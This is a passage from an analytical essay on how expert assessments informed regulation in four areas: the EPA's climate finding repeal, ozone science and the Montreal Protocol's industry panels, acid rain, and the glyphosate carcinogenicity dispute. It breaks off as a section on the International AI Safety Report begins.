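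In the scenario closest to the old standards, the EPA assumed that regulation would halve emissions from American vehicles. According to the results Menton quotes, keeping the standards would lower the projected global temperature by 0.007 degrees Celsius by 2050 and 0.019 degrees by 2100. Projected sea level in 2100 would be about 0.7 centimetres lower, with a range from 0.2 to 2.4.

In Earthjustice's *Petition for Reconsideration of EPA’s Final Rule* (2026), sixteen health and environmental groups objected that global averages hide the damage within the United States and that the EPA had invented a test under which a contribution below 1 per cent does not count. Using the EPA's own inputs, they put the harm from American vehicle emissions at $17.6 trillion by 2100. This is an estimate by one side in a lawsuit, and it covers all the emissions rather than half of them. Still, a small share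 of a very large harm can be large. Even if both sides agreed on 0.019 degrees, they would still have to settle how small an effect must be before a government may ignore it, which cannot be determined by modelling.

Nobody outside the government could comment on this modelling before the rule became final. Courts normally hear only objections to an EPA rule that someone raised during the comment period. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to reopen the question if a critic could not have raised an important objection in time. The groups therefore petitioned the EPA to take comments on the new analysis, as did States and Local Governments (2026) in a separate petition. They argue that a final rule must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, which contained no such modelling. The EPA said it ran the models to evaluate conflicting data and conclusions in the comments.

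The challengers' complaint is reasonable, regardless of the models' quality. People could at least read and criticize the Climate Working Group's report before the rule became final. By replacing the report, the EPA removed a source produced in violation of one procedural law but exposed itself to a claim that it had broken another.

The Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit is hearing the challenges together in *American Public Health Association v. EPA*. Twenty-four states have sued to overturn the repeal, and 25 others have asked to join the case on the EPA's side, according to the court record in Martire (2026). The repeal took effect on 20 April 2026. Two days later, the court postponed setting a schedule for the main arguments until it had dealt with preliminary motions. In June the challengers gave notice that they would sue the EPA for failing to answer their petitions,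 and on 29 July they asked the court to pause the case for 30 days.

In mid-August there was still no timetable for the main arguments. *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026), a post on Watts Up With That?, a blog that opposes climate regulation, complained about the delay. In *Endangerment Finding Litigation Update*, Menton (2026) suspects the court of stalling until a Democratic president might take office in 2029. The administration has an interest in a quick ruling, since it wants to defend the repeal in the Supreme Court before it leaves office.

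The EPA has also moved to undo other greenhouse gas rules. *EPA's Policy Repeals May Spell Exit From Climate Regulation* (Goldberg, 2026) described this as groundwork for leaving climate regulation altogether. On 5 October the appeals court refused a request from a group of young people to suspend the repeal of the climate finding while their case continues, according to *Youths Lose Bid To Stay Repeal Of Climate Finding* (Lotshaw, 2026).

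## Ozone assessments that brought in industry experts

Most of the engineers who advised governments on replacing ozone-destroying chemicals worked for private companies. Some of these companies were rivals, and many depended on the chemicals. The engineers therefore had more to disagree about than the five people who wrote the Energy Department's report, who broadly agreed with one another before they began. Yet the engineers often told governments that the world could give up the chemicals faster than planned, and they were usually right. Before governments asked for their advice, other experts had spent a decade revising a single percentage estimate.

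### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone near the ground is a pollutant, which is why the EPA limits it. In the stratosphere, which begins roughly 10 kilometres up, it absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet radiation. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are synthetic gases that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators, foams and solvents. They are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees their chlorine. A chlorine atom then strips an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule and passes it to a loose oxygen atom:

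Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

Chlorine from CFCs is not used up when it destroys ozone, so a single atom can destroy thousands of ozone molecules. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland described the danger in 1974. According to Reason's *The Hole Story* (1992), a magazine article sceptical of the case against CFCs, they predicted that the stratosphere could lose 7 to 13 per cent of its ozone over the next century. The United States banned CFCs in aerosols in 1978, but as the encyclopedia entry *Ozone Layer Depletion* notes, industry went on using them for cooling, insulation and cleaning.

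Even small ozone losses mattered, because ultraviolet radiation at the ground rises by about twice the percentage of ozone lost (Los Angeles Times, 1986). The newspaper also cited a 1982 report from the US National Academy of Sciences, which predicted 12,000 to 30,000 additional cases of skin cancer for every 1 per cent of ozone lost. If that rate held for larger losses, losing 16.5 per cent would cause roughly 160,000 to 400,000 more cases than losing 3 per cent, and the Academy's own forecasts differed by about that much.

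### Four estimates in eight years

Academy committees published these estimates of how much ozone the world would eventually lose if it kept releasing CFCs:

| Year of report | Eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1976 | 7.5 per cent |
| 1979 | 16.5 per cent |
| 1982 | 5 to 9 per cent |
| 1984 | 2 to 4 per cent |

The estimates changed mainly because chemists kept remeasuring the reactions in the models. In 1977, for example, they found that one reaction that produces hydroxyl, a highly reactive fragment of a water molecule, ran much faster than they had thought. Hydroxyl frees chlorine from hydrogen chloride, which does not itself destroy ozone, so the predicted ozone loss rose. Later measurements of other reactions implied that the lower stratosphere held less hydroxyl, and the prediction fell. Modellers also began to include other gases that people were emitting, some of which offset the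 effect of CFCs. By 1984 the Academy thought that total ozone might increase.

Jacobs (1980), in *New assessments of ozone depletion*, reported that a British government study had called such estimates of doubtful significance. The British were right to doubt the numbers, but the estimates could be too low as well as too high, and the Academy's last one would soon look much too low.

All four estimates depended on reactions between gases. In the Antarctic winter, however, the stratosphere gets cold enough for ice clouds to form. Two compounds that normally keep chlorine from destroying ozone react on the ice surface and release chlorine gas. When the sun returns in spring, its light splits the gas into single atoms, which destroy ozone within weeks. Susan Solomon, who later co-chaired the IPCC's physical science group, recognised how much these surfaces matter. She discusses the discovery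 in Future of Life Institute's *Susan Solomon and Stephen Andersen on Saving the Ozone Layer*.

In October 1984 the British scientist Joe Farman and his colleagues detected, without using a model, an ozone loss of about 40 per cent over Antarctica. They published the finding in May 1985, and NASA confirmed the hole with satellite images that August. Scientists define an ozone hole as an area where the ozone overhead falls below 220 Dobson units, the standard unit for measuring the ozone layer's thickness. *A Hole in the Sky* dates the first hole to 1982, two years before the Academy issued its lowest estimate.

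The ozone hole showed that the models lacked an important process. It did not prove the figure of 2 to 4 per cent wrong, because a local loss in spring is not directly comparable with a global average decades ahead. Better measurements of the reactions in a model cannot reveal a reaction that nobody has included, so the estimate's fall from 16.5 per cent could easily have misled people into thinking that scientists were closing in on the answer. By contrast, the IPCC knew in 2007 that it was leaving out faster ice flow, and could warn its readers.

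### One assessment instead of several

In 1979 NASA and the Academy published assessments of CFCs, and the British government had its own, so a minister who disliked one estimate could cite another. Robert Watson, a NASA scientist who later chaired the IPCC, organised a joint assessment in 1985 under the World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the UN Environment Programme and several national agencies. The WMO chapter *Model Predictions* reviewed more than a dozen years of modelling, which had covered high-flying aircraft and fertilizers as well as CFCs, and concluded that CFCs and related gases remained the main threat to ozone.

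*Ozone and climate governance* (2018) disputes the lesson many people draw from the ozone case, that science drives policy and that scientists must present a united view for it to do so. The dates support that objection. The United States banned CFC aerosols while the estimates were still changing. On 16 September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required 50 per cent cuts in CFC use, before scientists had settled what caused the ozone hole. The joint assessment probably helped by giving negotiators the same account of the chemistry, but it did not compel them to act.

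The Ozone Trends Panel's findings, announced six months later, are the clearest case of an assessment that changed somebody's mind. NASA and other agencies set up the panel, again under Watson, to check the satellite record against instruments on the ground, because satellite instruments deteriorate in orbit and the drift in their readings can look like a loss of ozone. In March 1988 the panel announced that ozone had declined over the northern middle latitudes, where a large share of the world's people live, and that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole.

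Later that month DuPont, the world's largest producer of CFCs, announced that it would stop making them. Earlier in March its chairman had told US senators that the evidence did not justify drastic cuts. The company had promised in the 1970s to stop if reputable evidence showed that CFCs were harmful, and the panel's findings made that promise hard to evade. DuPont also had commercial reasons, since the treaty was about to shrink the market for CFCs and create one for substitutes, which it was developing. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner 2005) describes how DuPont and its British competitor ICI first opposed a binding treaty and then supported it, and how they influenced governments' negotiating positions throughout. The panel's findings best explain the timing of DuPont's announcement, while the prospect of selling substitutes helps explain why the company could afford to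 stop making CFCs.

### Engineers on the technology panels

Governments now needed to know how quickly everyone else could stop using CFCs. Two studies had tried and failed to answer this in 1979. The Rand Corporation, an American research institute, concluded that the United States could cut its use of CFCs by at most 25 per cent, whatever the price. An Academy committee put the limit at 50 per cent. Both had consulted industry, and the Academy's committee included a few industry experts. People who wanted deeper cuts did not know enough about factories to dispute these limits.

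*The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, an article by environmental policy scholar Edward Parson in *Issues in Science and Technology*, contrasts these studies with what followed. The Montreal Protocol provided for four panels of experts, on atmospheric science, the effects of ozone loss, technology and economics. Governments set them up somewhat hastily in late 1988 and left them free to choose their members and write their reports with little political oversight. After 1990 the technology panel became the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, or TEAP.

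The panel's organisers quickly decided that most of the expertise they needed was in private companies. They formed a separate group for each use, such as refrigeration, solvents, foams and aerosols. Most members came from companies that used CFCs, and the rest from trade associations, governments, universities and campaigning groups. Negotiators distrusted CFC manufacturers because of their long record of obstruction, so the panel excluded the manufacturers' experts until 1990.

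The producers still supplied evidence by sponsoring research. In early 1989, fifteen of them sponsored a study in which more than 50 scientists examined whether the substitutes were safe for people and the environment. That year's scientific assessment relied on the study extensively for its chapter on how strongly different gases deplete ozone and warm the climate.

Lending out its best engineers is a sacrifice for a company, especially when the people they advise may use that advice to regulate it. Parson thinks companies took part mainly because they needed help. The treaty already required large cuts, and many governments wanted to go further. A refrigerator maker that could not solve the problem alone could send an engineer to work on it with specialists from other companies. The meetings were protected from antitrust law, which might otherwise have treated them as collusion. Companies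 also learned which products would soon be in demand. The engineers enjoyed working with the best people in their field, many of whom they would otherwise have met only as competitors.

TEAP handled conflicts of interest by balancing them. For example, a group might include the maker of a new solvent who claimed it cleaned circuit boards as well as CFCs did, the maker of a rival process who would look for faults in that claim, and an electronics company that would have to use the replacement. All companies that sold alternatives wanted a fast transition, but the companies that had to buy them would suffer if it went too fast. Balancing interests works only when the members' expertise overlaps, because an engineer cannot challenge a claim about a process that only one company understands.

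The panel told governments how much each use of a chemical could be cut, and by when, but avoided telling them what to do. Its first assessment was ready before the governments met in London in 1990 and agreed to end CFC production in industrialised countries by 2000. Two years later, in Copenhagen, they brought the date forward to 1996. According to Parson, the panel's judgements usually proved accurate or slightly cautious, and critics called them too timid about as often as too bold. By 2002 the treaty had reduced ozone-depleting chemicals by 95 per cent.

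Panel members also changed what they were assessing. Engineers who meet to ask whether a factory needs CFCs may find a way to do without them, whereas climate scientists cannot alter the climate's sensitivity by studying it. Many panel members then went back to their industries and persuaded others to copy what they had done. Some of the panel's forecasts came true partly because its members helped to bring them about.

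### Would it have worked without the treaty?

Parson argued that the panels succeeded because they could draw on private knowledge, and that the IPCC's work on cutting emissions was vague because it could not. He wanted similar groups for specific problems, such as the efficiency of steel plants, cars and household appliances. The Belfer Center's *One Expert's Opinion* (2003) promoted his book *Protecting the Ozone Layer* as a model for other large environmental problems.

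Industry experts were also available in 1979, but their statements then supported the industry's view that cuts would be difficult and costly. By 1989, the treaty had given companies a reason to want substitutes. Parson called a strong private interest in the group's success the most important requirement, and found that existing or expected regulation was the best source of that interest. He also observed that when panel members thought they could block further controls, serious experts stayed away and the reports were technically weak. This is better evidence than TEAP's overall success because it compares groups working under the same treaty, though his essay does not name the groups.

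Parson's argument is therefore less useful to a government that has not yet decided to act. Industry experts joined the panels because rules had already been agreed, and their findings made stricter rules possible, but the panels did not produce the first 50 per cent cut. Parson thought that a modest price on emissions, or a credible threat of regulation, might be enough to start the process. That is plausible, but the ozone case cannot confirm it because the companies faced a binding treaty. AI developers that agree to let a government test their models may have quite different reasons for cooperating.

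It also helped that substitutes for CFCs already existed or could be developed soon. CFC producers had begun work on them in the 1970s, so some of what the panels reported was probably already in company laboratories. This supports Parson's claim that the important knowledge was private. But a panel can only report solutions that exist or that its members can find in a year or two, and many industries have no such substitute.

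Profit made cooperation easier but also favoured substitutes that companies could sell. These included hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments had to agree the Kigali Amendment to reduce HFCs too.

Expert advice carried much less weight for methyl bromide, a pesticide that farmers used to fumigate soil, than it had for CFCs. The treaty and its expert panels were the same, but this time the advice went against an industry that wanted to keep its product and a powerful government that supported it. *Neoliberal Knowledge* describes how American officials backed industry requests for large exemptions from the ban. Technical experts judged the ban by its costs and benefits to society as a whole, while the officials preferred to ask whether it would disrupt the market for particular growers.

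### The acid rain programme

In 1980 the US Congress set up the ten-year National Acid Precipitation Assessment Program (NAPAP) to find out what acid rain was damaging and what to do about it. Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and nitrogen oxides, largely from power stations and vehicles, react in the air. Halfway through the programme, a House subcommittee chairman who was worried about its progress asked GAO, Congress's auditing agency, how many assessments NAPAP had issued.

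NAPAP published an interim assessment in late 1987. Kulp wrote in *Acid Rain* that the final assessment and detailed scientific reports were due in 1990. By then Congress was already working on a law that President George H. W. Bush had proposed in 1989, and he signed the Clean Air Act Amendments in November 1990. Politicians had thus largely settled the size of the cuts before they had the final assessment that Congress had commissioned to advise them. The main requirement was that power companies cut their annual sulphur dioxide emissions to 8.5 million tons below the 1980 level by 2010 (EPA 1999).

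The agencies involved give a more favourable account. The EPA credited NAPAP with the "scientific underpinning" of the law, and in a later report to Congress NAPAP (2010) described the research of the 1980s as having "culminated in" it. The claim is partly fair, although both had reason to present the programme as a success. Scientists published their studies throughout the decade, so legislators did not need the final volume to learn that power stations produced most of the sulphur. But they lacked a timely judgement about how much each possible cut would achieve and at what cost.

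Delivering the final assessment earlier might not have given legislators what they needed either. *Benefit-cost implications of acid rain controls*, a 1991 evaluation of the assessment, praised its scientific contributions but found key gaps in the costs and benefits that mattered most to policy. The programme had spent a decade improving its knowledge of lakes, forests and air chemistry, but a legislator choosing between two limits also needed to know the costs and benefits of each.

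NAPAP also missed a later deadline. The 1990 law required another report from it in 1996, but the report did not reach Congress until 1998, after New York State had threatened to sue. TEAP's engineers had a narrower subject and an easier task, but they also worked to a different timetable, giving governments partial answers before each round of decisions and correcting them before the next.

### Checking company figures against the air

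Even a well-balanced panel can share a mistaken assumption. The Montreal Protocol does not restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstocks (ingredients for other chemicals). Governments made this exception because they assumed that only 0.5 per cent of the amount produced would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues conclude in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026) that industrial emissions are now slowing the ozone layer's recovery. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that the 2022 ozone assessment had already found larger emissions of feedstock chemicals than expected.

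Scientists can discover such errors because anyone with a suitable instrument can measure the gases in the air. They have found a similar gap between the emissions of HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas, that countries report and the amount in the atmosphere. Finding the source is harder, and so is getting governments to respond. Governments postponed a decision on feedstocks in November 2025, according to IISD, a research institute that covers environmental negotiations. A year later in Kigali, according to the UN's Ozone Secretariat, they encouraged countries to share HFC-23 measurements voluntarily and asked the scientific panel for more analysis, but could not agree on arrangements for new monitoring stations in regions that have few.

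Governments still rely on TEAP for practical advice. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026) lists aircraft fire extinguishers, medical inhalers and the money that poorer countries need among TEAP's recent subjects. Industry experts now also work on the scientific assessment. One co-author of the 2026 edition belongs to both TEAP and the trade association for American makers of air conditioners and refrigerators.

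That assessment is the latest in a series that appears every four years. NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) gives the end of 2026 as the release date for the full report, but the executive summary is already out. The scientists settled the summary at a meeting in Geneva in July, without the line-by-line negotiation with governments that the IPCC requires. Besides the usual measurements, the assessment covers how spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the planet would affect ozone.

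The previous assessment, from 2022, projected that under existing policies ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. A single year can be misleading because Antarctic weather affects the size of the hole. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, and the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade, at 10.5 million square miles. Paul Newman, a long-serving leader of NASA's ozone research, estimated in The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) that that year's hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chlorine and bromine levels of 2000.

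## Glyphosate and the use of unpublished company studies

Companies lent engineers to the ozone panels voluntarily, but the law requires pesticide makers to give regulators safety studies before they can sell a product. For decades, hardly anyone outside the agencies could read those studies. In 2015 this lack of access became part of a public dispute about glyphosate, the world's most widely used weedkiller, which Monsanto had sold as Roundup since the 1970s. The German company Bayer bought Monsanto in 2018.

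In March 2015 the International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC), part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans". Later that year the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) concluded that glyphosate was unlikely to cause cancer, and the EPA agreed in 2016. The three bodies had reviewed different studies and asked different questions about different substances.

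### Studies that the law requires

A company seeking approval for a pesticide must pay for a standard set of tests and submit the results. Laboratories usually follow international test guidelines and Good Laboratory Practice, a code for running and recording experiments. The code helps an inspector reconstruct what a laboratory did, but it cannot ensure that the laboratory chose the most revealing test. The 2021 commentary *Novel strategies and new tools to curtail the health effects of pesticides* criticises regulators for giving little weight to sound studies done outside the code. This puts university scientists at a disadvantage, because few of them work under the code.

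Companies treated the full reports as commercial property, partly because a rival could use them to get its own version approved. Regulators published summaries instead. IARC relies on published evidence, so its experts could use a company study only if a regulator had described it in print. For most of the animal tests of glyphosate, they had summaries published by the EPA in 1993 and by a UN panel on pesticide residues in 2004.

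In an April 2019 document, which Bayer quotes on its website, the EPA called its own evaluation "more robust" than IARC's because IARC considers only published data. The EPA did have more studies to review, but outsiders had to rely on its account of what the additional ones contained.

### What each body assessed

Two articles compare the assessments in detail, both written by people with a stake in the answer. *How did the US EPA and IARC reach diametrically opposed conclusions* (Benbrook, 2019) compares the EPA's assessment with IARC's. Benbrook had worked since 2016 as an expert witness for people suing over Roundup, though he states that their lawyers had no part in the article. *Glyphosate toxicity and carcinogenicity* (Tarazona, Court-Marques and colleagues, 2017) compares IARC's assessment with the EU's. Tarazona and colleagues worked for EFSA and the German institute for risk assessment,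 and had helped to produce the EU assessment they were defending.

| | IARC | EFSA | EPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can it cause cancer under some circumstances? | Can it cause cancer, and what is the risk in use? | Is it likely to cause cancer at doses people meet? |
| Substance | Pure glyphosate and products together | Pure glyphosate; member states assess products | Mainly pure glyphosate |
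| Exposure | Any, including farm work | Food, and people who spray or live nearby | Mainly food and drink after legal use |
| Studies | Published studies and official summaries of company ones | Full company reports and published studies | Company reports and published studies |
| Conclusion | Probably carcinogenic | Unlikely to be carcinogenic | Not likely to be carcinogenic at relevant doses |

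The difference between hazard and risk explains less of the split between IARC and regulators than Kabat (2019) suggests in *Who's Afraid of Roundup?* People often attribute the split to IARC assessing hazard and regulators assessing risk, and Kabat objected that IARC therefore considers evidence that has little to do with actual human exposure. IARC's "probably" does describe the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the danger. But EFSA judged the hazard too, using similar definitions of "limited" and "sufficient" evidence, and still disagreed with IARC.

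The choice of substance matters more, because farmers spray products that combine glyphosate with surfactants, detergent-like chemicals that help it get into leaves and can help it get into animal cells. In laboratory comparisons that Benbrook collected, these products harmed human cells at concentrations roughly 20 to 300 times lower than pure glyphosate did. Tarazona and colleagues agreed that some surfactants are far more toxic to cells than glyphosate and may damage DNA.

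The EU tests ingredients separately so that regulators can restrict whichever one does the harm. That is reasonable, but EFSA's main conclusion therefore covers a substance that nobody uses by itself. Outside researchers cannot easily assess the complete products, because manufacturers do not disclose their full recipes.

The bodies also considered different groups of people. The EPA concentrated on residues in food and drink, while IARC included workers and people who live near sprayed land. A leaking backpack sprayer can soak a worker's skin for hours, which gives a far higher dose than food does. Benbrook also criticised EFSA for concentrating on diet, but that criticism fits the EPA better, because EFSA had set an exposure limit for people who apply glyphosate and said they needed protective equipment.

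### How they read the tumours

IARC and EFSA both relied almost entirely on company studies to judge whether glyphosate causes cancer in animals, because only one published study of pure glyphosate was usable. IARC's experts reanalysed summaries of the company studies and found that some tumours became more common as the dose rose.

In one study, laboratory staff gave glyphosate to three groups of 50 male mice and none to a fourth. Four mice in the highest-dose group developed haemangiosarcoma, a cancer of the blood vessels, and none in the other groups did. The evidence looks stronger when all four groups are compared than when only the highest-dose and untreated groups are. If glyphosate had no effect, all four cases would fall in the highest-dose group about once in 280 times in the first comparison and about once in 17 times in the second. The second result narrowly misses the usual threshold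 for statistical significance, which is once in 20.

IARC gave weight to the trend across all the groups. EFSA noted that the direct comparison was not significant and that untreated mice in the laboratory's earlier experiments had developed the cancer at similar rates. In another study, mice that received almost five times the dose did not develop it. EFSA also discounted tumours that appeared at doses high enough to make the animals ill in other ways, since damaged tissue can form tumours as it regrows. These are good reasons to doubt that glyphosate caused the four cases.

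EFSA had five usable animal studies that IARC did not, two in mice and three in rats. The rat studies showed no increase in tumours and might have made IARC's experts more cautious about linking glyphosate to cancer. The mouse studies would probably have had the opposite effect on experts who gave weight to trends. One showed rising trends for three kinds of tumour, one of them benign, though only at doses more than four times the recommended maximum. The other showed a trend for one kind, at a dose below that maximum.

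IARC and the EU drew their evidence on people from the same published papers. Several studies compared people who had non-Hodgkin lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, with people who did not, and some found that the patients were more likely to have used glyphosate. The only study that followed users over time found no clear increase in risk, estimating it at 1.1 times that of other people, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 1.9. *Differences in the carcinogenic evaluation of glyphosate* (Portier, 2016) defended IARC's decision to call this "limited evidence", on the grounds that the studies comparing patients with other people were of high quality. Most of the EU's experts called the evidence "very limited" and gave more weight to the study that followed users.

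Because IARC relied on published work, it also left out evidence in glyphosate's favour. In 2017 the Reuters journalist Kate Kelland, whose reporting Kabat cites, revealed that the chair of IARC's expert group had known of newer results from the study that followed users. Those results showed no link with lymphoma but were still unpublished.

### Benbrook's count

The sharpest disagreement was about whether glyphosate damages DNA, which can lead to cancer. Benbrook listed the tests the EPA and IARC had cited and counted how many were positive, meaning that at least one dose had a statistically significant effect.

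| Substance tested | Company tests | Positive | Published tests | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure glyphosate | 52 | 1 (2 per cent) | 52 | 35 (67 per cent) |
| Products | 43 | 0 | 65 | 49 (75 per cent) |

Companies and other scientists ran different kinds of tests, so these figures alone do not show that companies hid the damage. More than half of the company tests looked for mutations in bacteria. These tests are cheap, and the EPA requires only one for an active ingredient, but companies submitted 51, all negative. Other scientists published seven, of which six were negative. More than half of the published tests looked for direct damage to DNA, and most of these were positive. Companies had run only two tests of this kind.

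Outside these two kinds of test, company laboratories reported 1 positive result in 42 and other scientists reported 27 in 45, so the choice of test does not explain the whole gap. In the micronucleus test in live mammals, which detects stray pieces of chromosome in cells, the gap is clearer for products than for pure glyphosate. For pure glyphosate, companies reported 1 positive result in 14 and published studies reported 2 in 6, a difference that chance alone would produce about one time in five. For products, companies reported none in 15 and published studies reported 7 in 13, a difference that chance alone would very rarely produce.

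Even tests of the same type can differ in dose, the product tested and how scientists give it to the animal. Benbrook found that company authors sometimes saw an effect but called the result negative because the dose was excessive or the cells were already dying. He suspected they did this too readily, but conceded that nobody knows how regulators decide whether such dismissals are justified. Nobody knows, either, how many tests companies never submitted or how many dull negative results university scientists never published.

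Tarazona and colleagues had already answered similar arguments from IARC before Benbrook's article appeared. They considered tests in mammals more relevant to people than tests in fish or worms, and noted that the positive results in mammals came mainly from injections into the abdomen at nearly lethal doses. Dying cells break up their own DNA, so damage at these doses need not mean that glyphosate attacks DNA directly. Their reply is fairly convincing for pure glyphosate but weaker for products containing it, since they accepted that regulators could not rule out genetic damage from some of these products.

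### How much access explains

Access to the company studies made the most difference to the evidence on DNA damage. In Benbrook's table, 72 per cent of the published tests were positive, but adding the company tests lowers the share to 40 per cent. IARC's experts could not see most of the company tests. They might have reached the same conclusion if they had, because they gave particular weight to studies of people in Colombia and Ecuador who had been near glyphosate spraying. Those studies found signs of genetic damage in four of five groups.

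The EPA could read everything that IARC had read, but Benbrook calculated that the EPA took full account of only 27 of the 118 tests in IARC's main tables. Most of the others tested formulated products or used animals other than mammals, and the EPA had chosen to treat both kinds of test as less relevant.

Even Benbrook, a witness for the plaintiffs, thought that IARC would probably not have chosen "probably carcinogenic" if it had limited its assessment as the regulators did. This suggests that decisions about which substances and exposures to assess explain most of the disagreement between IARC and the EPA. The disagreement between IARC and EFSA also depended heavily on how each interpreted ambiguous tumours. The lack of access to company studies explains a smaller part of both disagreements, but it made them harder to settle because independent scientists could not examine the evidence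 that regulators relied on.

### Courts and the transparency regulation

Members of the European Parliament and a private researcher asked EFSA for unpublished glyphosate studies. EFSA withheld the parts they wanted, citing the companies' commercial interests. In March 2019 the EU's General Court overturned both refusals. The judges reasoned that farmers release glyphosate into the environment, so studies of its effects contain information about emissions. Under EU law, the public interest in seeing such information outweighs commercial interests.

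The EU adopted a broader rule that June. Regulation 2019/1381, which has applied since 27 March 2021, requires EFSA to publish the studies supporting an application early in its assessment, except for details it accepts as confidential. Companies must also notify EFSA when they commission a study, and leaving that study out of an application without a good reason can delay the application. This addresses one of Benbrook's complaints, because companies can no longer omit an unfavourable study without EFSA knowing it was commissioned. The regulation does not cover applications made before it took effect, including the one glyphosate's makers had submitted to renew its approval.

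According to EHN's *New analysis raises questions about EPA’s classification on glyphosate weed killer*, scientists in the US EPA's own research office and on its outside panel had found fault with the agency's cancer classification of glyphosate. In June 2022 the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit threw out the human health part of the EPA's 2020 decision on glyphosate. The EPA had written that it could not determine whether glyphosate was linked to non-Hodgkin lymphoma, yet it had chosen the category "not likely to be carcinogenic". The judges found these positions inconsistent and ruled that the agency had not followed its own cancer guidelines, but they did not find that glyphosate causes cancer. The EPA already had the full company reports, so better access would not have prevented these mistakes.

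### The review that Monsanto staff helped to write

Outsiders could not read the original studies, so they depended on reviews by people who could. The most influential review, by Gary Williams, Robert Kroes and Ian Munro, appeared in 2000 and concluded that Roundup posed no health risk to humans. In an email made public through a lawsuit in 2017, a Monsanto employee proposed that the company write a new paper and have outside scientists "just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added that Monsanto had handled the 2000 review this way.

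Other authors kept citing the review. Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025) reports that Alexander Kaurov and Naomi Oreskes, the historian who co-wrote *Discerning Experts*, found it among the most cited 0.1 per cent of papers on glyphosate. New Zealand's health service used it in guidelines in 2024, according to Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*. Kaurov and Oreskes asked the journal to retract it in July 2025. Martin van den Berg, one of the journal's chief editors, said nobody had complained to him about it before.

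Van den Berg retracted the review in late 2025. He objected that Monsanto employees had apparently written parts of it without credit, and that the authors had based their conclusions about cancer on unpublished Monsanto studies although other studies existed. According to Nestle's (2026) list of the points in the retraction notice, the authors may also have taken undisclosed payments from the company. Bayer replied that the review's acknowledgements had thanked Monsanto's scientists for their contributions. In *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*, Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026) called on the journal to reverse its decision.

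The retraction notice took no position on whether glyphosate causes cancer. Regulators could read the company studies themselves, so retracting a review of those studies should not change their conclusions much. The EPA told The New Lede that its new assessment would not rely on the retracted review (*Citing "serious ethical concerns," journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study*, 2025). The retraction matters more to doctors and local officials, who had few other sources and did not know that the manufacturer had helped write the review.

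### Where regulators stood in late 2026

The EPA planned to publish its new assessment of glyphosate's effects on health by the end of 2026. It will cover products and exposure at work, according to The National Law Review's *EPA and HHS Announce New Scientific Partnership to Strengthen Glyphosate Review* (2026). Benbrook accused the agency of neglecting both. In September the EPA also agreed to share research with the US health department, but the EPA alone will decide whether glyphosate stays on sale. In August it had asked the public to check its list of published studies for gaps. A law firm commenting in The National Law Review's *EPA Releases Glyphosate Human Health Open Literature Search Document for Public Comment* (2026) thought the EPA was unlikely to change its conclusions significantly.

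The assessment will carry more weight than earlier ones because of a Supreme Court decision in June. The justices ruled seven to two that people cannot sue Bayer under state law for leaving a cancer warning off the label, according to Inside Retail's *How has the US changed course on pesticides?*. The ruling may also make company records harder to obtain, since a lawsuit rather than a regulator made Monsanto's emails public.

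Glyphosate is approved in Europe until 15 December 2033. The latest challenge came from a study of 1,020 rats coordinated by the Ramazzini Institute in Italy. Its researchers tested pure glyphosate and two products at three doses, the lowest equal to the EU's acceptable daily intake, and reported more tumours in several organs. G4Food's *Glifosatul, din nou în centrul controversei* reports that German officials asked for the raw data because some of the tumours did not clearly increase with the dose. The European Commission then told its agencies to obtain the unpublished data from the independent researchers.

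By November the European Chemicals Agency, which assesses hazard, had decided that the study did not justify classifying glyphosate as a carcinogen. EFSA is now considering the risk and expects to report by July 2027, according to FarmingUK's *Farmers handed glyphosate reprieve as future use hangs in balance* (2026). Britain published its own draft assessment in December and extended glyphosate's approval for a year while it consults.

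The Commission has also proposed approving most pesticides indefinitely. Companies must currently apply for renewal every 10 to 15 years and submit up-to-date evidence. BNT's *ЕС променя правилата за одобрение на пестицидите* cites an analysis of 241 substances due for reassessment since 2011. Regulators refused to renew 54 because they had proved more dangerous than expected, and manufacturers either did not apply to renew another 111 or withdrew their applications before a decision. According to UA.News' *Єврокомісія пропонує безстроково схвалювати активні речовини пестицидів*, the proposal would make safety checks exceptional and make regulators, rather than manufacturers, responsible for them. An agency would then need some reason to suspect a pesticide before reviewing the evidence again.

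## The International AI Safety Report and the UN scientific panel on AI

The scientists who assess frontier AI for the world's governments rely on what developers and outside researchers publish, much as IARC's experts did with glyphosate. They have no power to demand a company's safety studies, as pesticide regulators can before they let a company sell a product.

The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, a review of research, in 2023. In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts that also produces assessments. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist in Montreal and winner of the Turing Award, chairs the report and co-chairs the panel.

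### How experts wrote the 2026 report

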